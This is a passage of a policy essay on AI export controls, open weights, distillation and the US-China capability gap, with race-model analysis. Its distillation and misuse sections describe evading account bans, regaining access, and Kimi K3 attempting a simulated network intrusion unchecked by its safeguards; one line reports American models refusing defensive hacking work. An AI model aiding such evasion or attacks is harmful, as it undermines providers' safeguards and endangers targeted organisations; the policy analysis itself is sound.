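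A 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which Gibbons quotes, argues that people also overrate the nuclear system when they hold it up as a model. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian translation of the article's first part, lists the countries that gave up on the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, including a threat to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure, and they acquired it.

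This history suggests that withholding AI from China would be hard. The United States had most influence over countries that depended on it for protection, and China doesn't. China can also afford an expensive programme and already has one. But the history doesn't show that wide release is safe, and the Foreign Affairs article doesn't claim that it does. The article uses the differences between the technologies to argue that AI will be harder to govern. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the article, adds that governing AI is also harder because there has been no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action.

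Gibbons wants more restraint than most companies now show. The American military holds its nuclear weapons to a standard called surety, which means keeping them safe, secure and under control. She argues that AI companies, by contrast, depend on spreading their products quickly, and that their chief executives decide on releases without being elected or facing anything like impeachment. She would strictly limit AI that improves itself and might delay the public release of more capable models. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also put governing AI at home ahead of international schemes.

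The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the clearest case against withholding in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and shouldn't be treated as a separate species (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They don't mean that its effects will be small. In slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. They consider nonproliferation infeasible and probably counterproductive, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

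Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse. For example, a hospital might keep working backups in case hackers get in. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The hospital's backups would still work even if smugglers got around a chip ban.

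Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, however, that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because acting against a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society. They warn that governments which neglect resilience may be forced into nonproliferation anyway. The slow timetable they expect, like Ding's, is less reassuring about hacking than about the economy. Resilience and nonproliferation can also work together, since a delay of a few months is most useful to a country that uses it to repair its defences.

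### Jensen Huang's objections

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has attacked the comparison more bluntly than the academics. In April 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised Amodei's line about selling nuclear weapons with Boeing casings, Huang called it "lunacy". He called Patel's comparison of chips with enriched uranium "a lousy analogy". According to Wccftech, he has said nobody needs atomic bombs but everyone needs AI. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his own family.

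Huang's company, Nvidia, sells those chips, and he openly complained that the controls made one layer of the AI industry lose an entire market to benefit another. He also asked Patel to acknowledge that every extra sale helps American technology. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but some of his arguments are better than others. For example, we can't infer much about a data centre full of much more powerful chips from a billion harmless graphics cards.

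Huang's more serious argument was that China already has enough chips, energy and researchers to train a model like Mythos Preview. Patel answered that extra computing power still helps a country train such a model sooner and run more copies of it. Huang never really answered this. He said that the United States should always have more computing power and get the best chips first, which concedes that the amount matters. So his objection is to how strict the controls are, since he too wants America to stay ahead.

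The uranium comparison favors Huang's position more than either man noticed. Suppliers do send reactor fuel abroad, on conditions, though Patel assumed that nobody should export enriched uranium. Treating chips like uranium could therefore mean selling some of them to buyers who accept inspection. American policy already partly worked this way in July 2026, when approved Chinese buyers could get Nvidia's H200 chips but not the newer Blackwell ones, according to Hindustan Times. How useful such conditions are depends on whether anyone can check what buyers do with the chips.

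### The open-weight letter

The argument over access became a public dispute in July 2026. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had nearly matched the best American models, and reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using such models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. It noted that companies selling closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones.

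Two days later, on 24 July, Huang used his first post on X to share a letter defending open weights. The letter had 25 signatories then, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft, first makes an economic case for open models. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on a published model without training their own, and can use cheap specialised models when they don't need the best one. They can keep their data on their own machines and don't depend on one supplier. Competition between suppliers should lower prices. The signatories want the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power,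 pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

On research, the letter compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly right. As Hindustan Times explains, a programmer can read open-source code line by line, but weights are a finished network, without the training data or method. Outside researchers can still learn a great deal by running tests that a company would not allow on its servers. Repairs are harder, because a fix to an open-source program protects the honest users who install it, while a criminal can avoid a safeguard added to an open-weight model by keeping the old copy.

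The signatories admit that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are risky too, because intruders can breach them and relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June supports the point about suppliers, since every customer lost the model at once.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips that run open models, cloud companies rent out the machines, and software firms can build products on open models for less money. The letter also doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything. OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their strongest models closed, and Axios observed that both still depended on selling closed models. Their signatures are therefore not evidence that either company thinks frontier weights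 are safe to release.

### Amodei's reply and the defenders' advantage

Amodei replied on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he rejected accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its business from competition. In the reply, which Anthropic published, he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning open weights.

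He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models because a ban would address neither of his main fears, a dictatorship having the strongest AI and attackers misusing AI. A dictatorship could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, regardless of what American companies download. He thinks open weights increase the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks, but that the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

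Instead he repeated his calls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation. The letter's signatories also accept legal action against unlawful copying. He would require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, ideally in every country, including China.

Amodei's proposed testing rule would let the government block dangerous models. An open-weight model with strong hacking or biological capabilities would have more trouble passing than a closed one, because users can remove its safeguards. The rule might therefore keep the most capable open models off the market without banning open weights as a category. Amodei says tests should decide this and mentions research that might make open weights safer. A Chinese developer could ignore the rule unless Beijing agreed to it.

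Amodei and the signatories disagree most sharply about defenders. The letter says defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more. A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose publishing a model multiplies the number of capable attackers by *a*, and lets defenders repair a fraction *r* of the flaws those attackers could use. If attackers choose flaws at random, the number of successful attacks changes by a factor of *a*(1 − *r*). Publishing reduces attacks only if

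*r* > 1 − 1/*a*.

Defenders must repair more than half the flaws if the number of attackers doubles, and more than 90 per cent if it rises tenfold. Real attackers look for the flaws that remain, so the true requirement is higher.

In biology, *r* may be close to zero for years, because Amodei expects a defence against a weaponised virus to take years even in the best case. Almost any increase in attackers would then do harm. In software, defenders can do much better, but only if they install the patches.

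Vetted programmes such as Project Glasswing try to give defenders the model without adding attackers, but they miss many defenders. In July, Hugging Face had to turn to a Chinese model when American ones refused to help. Better vetting might have solved that problem, but an open-weight model was available immediately. The best time to withhold a hacking model is before anyone else has published a comparable one. After that, another release adds few attackers (*a* stays close to 1), so even a modest benefit to defenders can justify it.

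### Countries left out

Most countries have no frontier AI developer of their own. A health ministry in West Africa can download an open-weight model, keep patients' records on its own computers, and go on using the model if the US government later restricts access. It still needs chips, so open weights reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers but don't end it. The ministry may also end up using a Chinese model. Hindustan Times describes the Chinese company Z.ai as offering its GLM-5.2 model under an unrestricted licence while American laboratories become more closed.

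Some proposals for controlling AI would leave such countries with even less. According to the Foreign Affairs article, Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has suggested that only states with good enough domestic regulation should have powerful chips. Hatz cites the criticism that clubs of advanced states can divide the world into haves and have-nots, a complaint that many countries also make about the nuclear system.

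The nuclear precedent includes sharing as well as secrecy. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan of 1953 offered countries nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict the inputs that non-members can buy. A country could gain a great deal from joining, though it would have to trust the other members to keep sharing.

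### What the nuclear comparison is still good for

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can supply concepts, such as the mutual vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from nuclear strategy. Such concepts can also help people say exactly where AI and nuclear weapons differ.

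Failed nuclear policies and differences between AI and nuclear technology can also be instructive. The Baruch Plan is a warning against asking a rival to accept permanent inferiority. Many scholars have explained why an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would struggle to inspect software, and some have turned to monitoring chips instead. They learned this from a difference between the technologies, so listing more differences doesn't show that comparing the two is useless. Hatz argues that the radical nuclear proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss radical proposals for AI, such as international control of computing power.

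Her review can't show how often the comparison misleads people. She included only studies that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so their writers already thought that history was worth consulting. They also had room to explain where the comparison fails, which a chief executive usually lacks in a television interview.

Horowitz and Kahn criticise the habit of copying nuclear policy, so they can accept nearly everything Hatz says. Her defence also does little to support Amodei's remark about North Korea. He used the comparison to argue that a particular sale was wrong, and that argument works only if a chip resembles a bomb in what the buyer can do with it.

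## How long withholding delays a rival

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Testers usually put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Withholding explains only part of that gap. American AI companies also have far more money and customers, so they would probably lead for a while even if nothing were withheld. But China would probably be further behind if its companies hadn't found so many ways around the restrictions.

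### Estimates of the gap

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single index of model ability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In the summer it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

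By contrast, Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the gap between the US and China "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In July, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6 per cent, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

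The percentages are much less informative than they look. The previous year's AI Index took its figure from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the 2026 figure appears to be the same kind of number. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings. If the leading model has about 1,500 points, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, so voters prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead to about 1.6 per cent, but voters would prefer the leading model's answer just as often.

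The choice of test matters even more. These are some of CAISI's percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4 | 57.2 |

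Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics and science tests, so an average of tests like those would show almost no gap. CAISI wrote the programming test and keeps it private, so developers can't train on it. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview. When American companies withhold their best models, comparisons like this one understate their lead.

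The gap also looks smallest just after a Chinese release. When Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September K3 was ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

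Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, a gap of 8 points on its index. But it also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A tester could reasonably call the same gap four, seven or eight months. The four-month estimate is probably lower than the others because the American frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026.

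These estimates all measure how long ago American models had the abilities that Chinese models have today. Someone deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long China will take to match it, which nobody can measure until it happens. Forecasts differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that open models have caught up twice as fast with each new generation. If that continued, the lead would soon shrink to weeks, but a few generations are weak evidence for a trend. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the United States cracks down on chips and distillation.

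### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

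The volume kept growing. Anthropic told two US senators in a June letter that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a larger Anthropic figure for Alibaba, more than 151 million messages in three months. These are all Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders can't check them.

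On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar accusation, calling Chinese developers' distillation of American models "aggressive, malicious and targeted", according to The Korea Times.

American officials had already raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a November Reuters investigation that appears in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The Chinese government's documents didn't tell companies to copy American models, but a policy that eight agencies published in January encouraged distillation to spread AI through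 manufacturing. Chinese developers have since asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap.

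The number of exchanges doesn't show how much copying helped. If copying explained most of a model's quality, the biggest copiers should have the best models. MiniMax made almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot built the model that alarmed Washington in July. Anthropic's February announcement doesn't mention Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. However, Z.ai may have distilled other companies' models or escaped detection, and a small number of good answers can also help a lot. In a 2024 project that Reuters found, Shanghai researchers selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

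The estimate of one half seems more plausible than either extreme. Distillation clearly saves a follower time, but the student model rarely matches all of the teacher's abilities, and the follower still needs chips to train it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The House report also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Banning fraudulent accounts does nothing about those sales.

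### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and manufactures about 50 times as much. China makes up some of the difference by using American chips, which should provide about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards. These cards, normally used for games and design, fall just below the limits in the export rules.

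Smugglers also supply China with chips. In one case they relabelled Nvidia's best chips with a made-up brand. Nobody outside the trade knows the total. In February, according to TechInformed, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained an upcoming model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. At a hearing the next day, a member of Congress complained of conflicting figures even for the H200s that China had bought. Enforcement can help, though. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

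Renting servers abroad was the biggest channel. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that by November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. The same year, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. Sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of this renting, but it is too recent to have had much effect on any Chinese model.

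China has so little computing power partly because of export controls and partly because some of its AI companies can't afford more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Those two start-ups would be short of chips even if Nvidia were allowed to sell them any chip it makes, although Alibaba and ByteDance could afford many more.

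China has plenty of electricity and researchers. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that neither makes up for its shortage of chips. Cheap power lowers the cost of running inefficient chips, but it doesn't produce more chips.

### What full enforcement might add

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China's models should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but the actual gap is only about six and a half months. These numbers allow a rough estimate of what tighter controls could achieve.

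A sixteenfold disadvantage is four halvings, so if it accounts for 13 months, each halving costs China about three and a quarter months. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, the expected gap without distillation is

3.25 × log₂ *R* months.

If China lost the two-thirds of its computing power that American chips are due to provide, *R* would rise from 16 to 48 and the gap would be about 18 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens the gap by about six and a half months.

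| | Distillation continues | Distillation stops |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its American chips | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| China loses its American chips | 12 months | 18 months |

On these figures, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is possible, but it would take better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. The United States can't take back chips already in China, and nobody knows how to stop distillation completely. The table is also based on the assumption that distillation, rather than Chinese engineering, accounts for the missing six and a half months. If engineering accounts for them, stopping distillation would not lengthen the lead, and China would be only about 12 months behind even if it lost every American chip.

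The calculation also leaves out the help that tighter controls would give to China's own chipmakers.

### Banned users and stolen access

Copying a model and training a rival takes months. A hostile state can avoid that delay by using the American model, and Anthropic's bans have often failed to prevent this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets matched those of state espionage. The operator used Claude to automate attacks on Ukrainian and other European government bodies. Chinese-speaking operators also used Claude to spy on about fifty organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports other cases linked to Iran and Yemen.

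Banned users often came back. One service used American servers to give covert access to life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate, some of whom were connected to military institutes. Anthropic banned the service's accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The restrictions on these countries were therefore failing to keep the institutions out, while presumably stopping many harmless people who obeyed them.

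Anthropic had more success in protecting its strongest models. It found only one case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was distillation. In some of the biology cases, its filters blocked dangerous requests on the better models, so the researchers used weaker ones that gave them mostly clerical help. The filters missed some worrying research that Anthropic hadn't designed them to catch. Still, blocking certain answers seems to have worked better than blocking access by country. Anthropic can describe only the users it noticed, and it may have missed the most skilled spies.

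Criminals also steal customers' access keys, which lets them use Claude at the customers' expense and under their names. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed and that the group never broke into the company's own systems.

Theft of a model's weights would be much more serious, because it would immediately close the gap for anyone who had the file and enough chips. The gap would reopen when the victim released a better model, unless the thief could use the stolen one to speed up its own research.

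### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful test of withholding, because Anthropic kept it from nearly everyone from the day it announced it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks later. CAISI tested it and Mythos Preview with their outer safeguards off, and the two were about equally good at a set of hard hacking puzzles, with GPT-5.5 scoring 70.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 65.6. GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at exploiting flaws in V8, where it scored 40.7 against 57.2.

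Open-weight models took much longer to catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute compares them with older closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that the institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2's closest match was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was a little longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. If Mythos Preview followed the same pattern, an open-weight model should have matched it between early August and early November 2026.

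Kimi K3 came out in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 per cent on the V8 test, better than GLM-5.2 but far below Mythos Preview's 57. The most serious result in this test is an exploit that lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best models produced one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

The two institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable models.

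The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because American companies block most requests for exploits, so the answers Chinese developers collect contain few examples to learn from. If so, the filters on public models have slowed rivals as well as criminals.

Attackers who rely on open-weight models had to wait more than three months for anything as good as Mythos Preview, and probably at least four. But Z.ai needed 4.3 months to match the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had sold to the public. Unless developers turn out to have needed much longer to match Mythos Preview, withholding it did little to slow them down. Withholding it did stop most people from using Mythos Preview itself in the meantime, which is what the defenders in Project Glasswing needed.

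### What a lead in months amounts to

Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be, and none had a clear answer. The question is hard partly because a month's lead matters more when AI is improving quickly.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A lead of *L* months is then a ratio in task length of

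2^(*L*/3.6).

| Lead | Ratio in task length | Follower's limit if the leader manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 4 | About 7 hours |
| 12 months | About 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | About 100 | 16 minutes |

The pace of AI progress is the best argument for caring about a delay of a few months. At the present pace, it takes seven months to go from a model that can do most of a day's work to one that can do three days' work.

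The example assumes that the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, but later, and that the doubling time stays the same. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, a 7.2-month lead would mean the leader's models could handle tasks only about twice as long. METR's tasks are also mostly software, and the longest figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. A model that is four times better by this measure may be only slightly better at planning a supply convoy or reading a satellite image.

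A fourfold lead in task length also doesn't give a country four times the military power. An army still has to put the model to use, and a follower can sometimes break a long job into shorter ones or have people do the parts its models can't. A follower can also make repeated attempts. K3 finished the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and at that rate an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But the simulation had no defenders, and failed attempts set off no alarms. A bank with a good security team would probably notice the attack long before the tenth attempt, but a small waterworks might not.

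## Whether a lead buys caution or speeds up the race

A company that is seven months ahead can spend that time testing its model or training the next one. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic expect a comfortable lead to make developers more careful, while their critics expect competition for the lead to make everyone hurry. "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 game-theory paper, suggests that both effects are real and the result depends on whether the lead or the hostility between rivals grows faster.

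### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some ability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the losers were.

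A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by ∆. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by going below *s* − ∆. It can do one of two things:

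- If it overtakes, it gets just under *s* − ∆, which is the chance that its own AI works.
- If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the leader's success is worth to it.

Overtaking is better when *s* − ∆ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > ∆/*e*. If the leader tries to be safer than that, the laggard will cut corners to get past, and the leader will have to cut corners in reply. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

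*s* = ∆/*e*,

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2, the laggard would have to give up 20 percentage points of safety to catch up. The table shows what happens as the lead and the enmity change.

| Lead (∆) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

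Doubling the lead makes the race much safer, but doubling the enmity as well cancels the gain. In the last row, the lead is 50 per cent larger than in the first, but enmity is 60 per cent higher, so the race is slightly more dangerous. In this model, withholding AI from a rival makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases the enmity.

What matters is the lead over the second-place team. If enmity is 1 and the teams' abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five, because the top two teams are usually closer together when there are five. This poses a problem for the case for withholding AI from China, because the company closest behind Anthropic is usually OpenAI.

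Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity. If enmity varies, the leader has to keep its safety below ∆/*e* for each rival, so the rival with the smallest ratio sets the limit. Suppose an American competitor is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.1, a ratio of 0.5, and a Chinese one is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5, a ratio of 0.6. Doubling the lead over the Chinese company would not let the leader be any safer, because the American company would still hold the limit at 0.5. A defender of chip controls can answer that American law could restrain the American competitor, and that the lead over China would then determine how careful everyone could be. That is roughly Amodei's plan, but it makes the benefit of a longer lead depend on a law that Congress has not passed.

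With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster falls from two-thirds to one-half if no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Teams that know they are almost level cut nearly all their precautions, while teams without that knowledge keep a moderate level. The same paper warns that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and lower enmity makes the race safer in every version of the model, so the result is not a clear case for secrecy over public rankings and government tests of foreign models.

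These numbers are not forecasts, and nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a value of ∆. The model also treats safety work purely as delay, although some of it helps a company sell its product. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, allowed the company to release Fable 5. The model leaves out war and misuse by customers, and it assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for precautions, when a real company might prefer to use some of it to gain market share. Perhaps most importantly, the model takes enmity as a fixed input, while people who argue about withholding disagree about how much withholding would raise it.

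### A laggard that is close enough to gamble

In the 2013 model, the leader always wins when abilities are known. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys the technology before it knows how to use it safely, and catching up would reduce the danger to both sides.

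A rough example, much simpler than their model, shows why. Let a disaster cost the laggard 1, losing cost it *e*, and winning cost it nothing. If it waits, it expects to lose. If it deploys a half-understood system, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses anyway. The gamble is the better choice when

*e* > *d*/(*w* + *d*).

Suppose the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. A laggard with a 30 per cent chance of winning takes that risk once its enmity passes 0.25, and the threshold rises to 0.67 if its chance is only 5 per cent. A laggard that has caught up no longer expects to lose by waiting, so it has less reason to take the risk.

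At the end of 2026, China looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one, since its best models are only months behind. If hostility is high, a slightly longer American lead could be the worst result, because Beijing might conclude that it will lose if it waits but still have a chance if it gambles. A two-year lead might discourage China from gambling, but to build one the United States would first have to pass through the shorter leads that might provoke a gamble. Hatz summarises this research as showing that closely matched competitors are dangerous, which is true only when hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak.

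Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make states more willing to use it, which partly or wholly offsets the safety gain. The release of Fable 5 partly fits this pattern. Better classifiers made each use of the model less dangerous, so Anthropic released to the public a kind of model it had previously limited to a few hundred organisations. Whether the total risk rose or fell depends on how well the classifiers work.

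### China's restrictions on its own AI

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including open models and unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports, from unnamed people familiar with the talks, that officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. The authorities already feared Mythos, and the founder of the Chinese security company 360 said the country needed its own equivalent.

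On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to send abroad the weights, source code and training methods of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would count if it passed any of three thresholds:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
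- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or number of uses.

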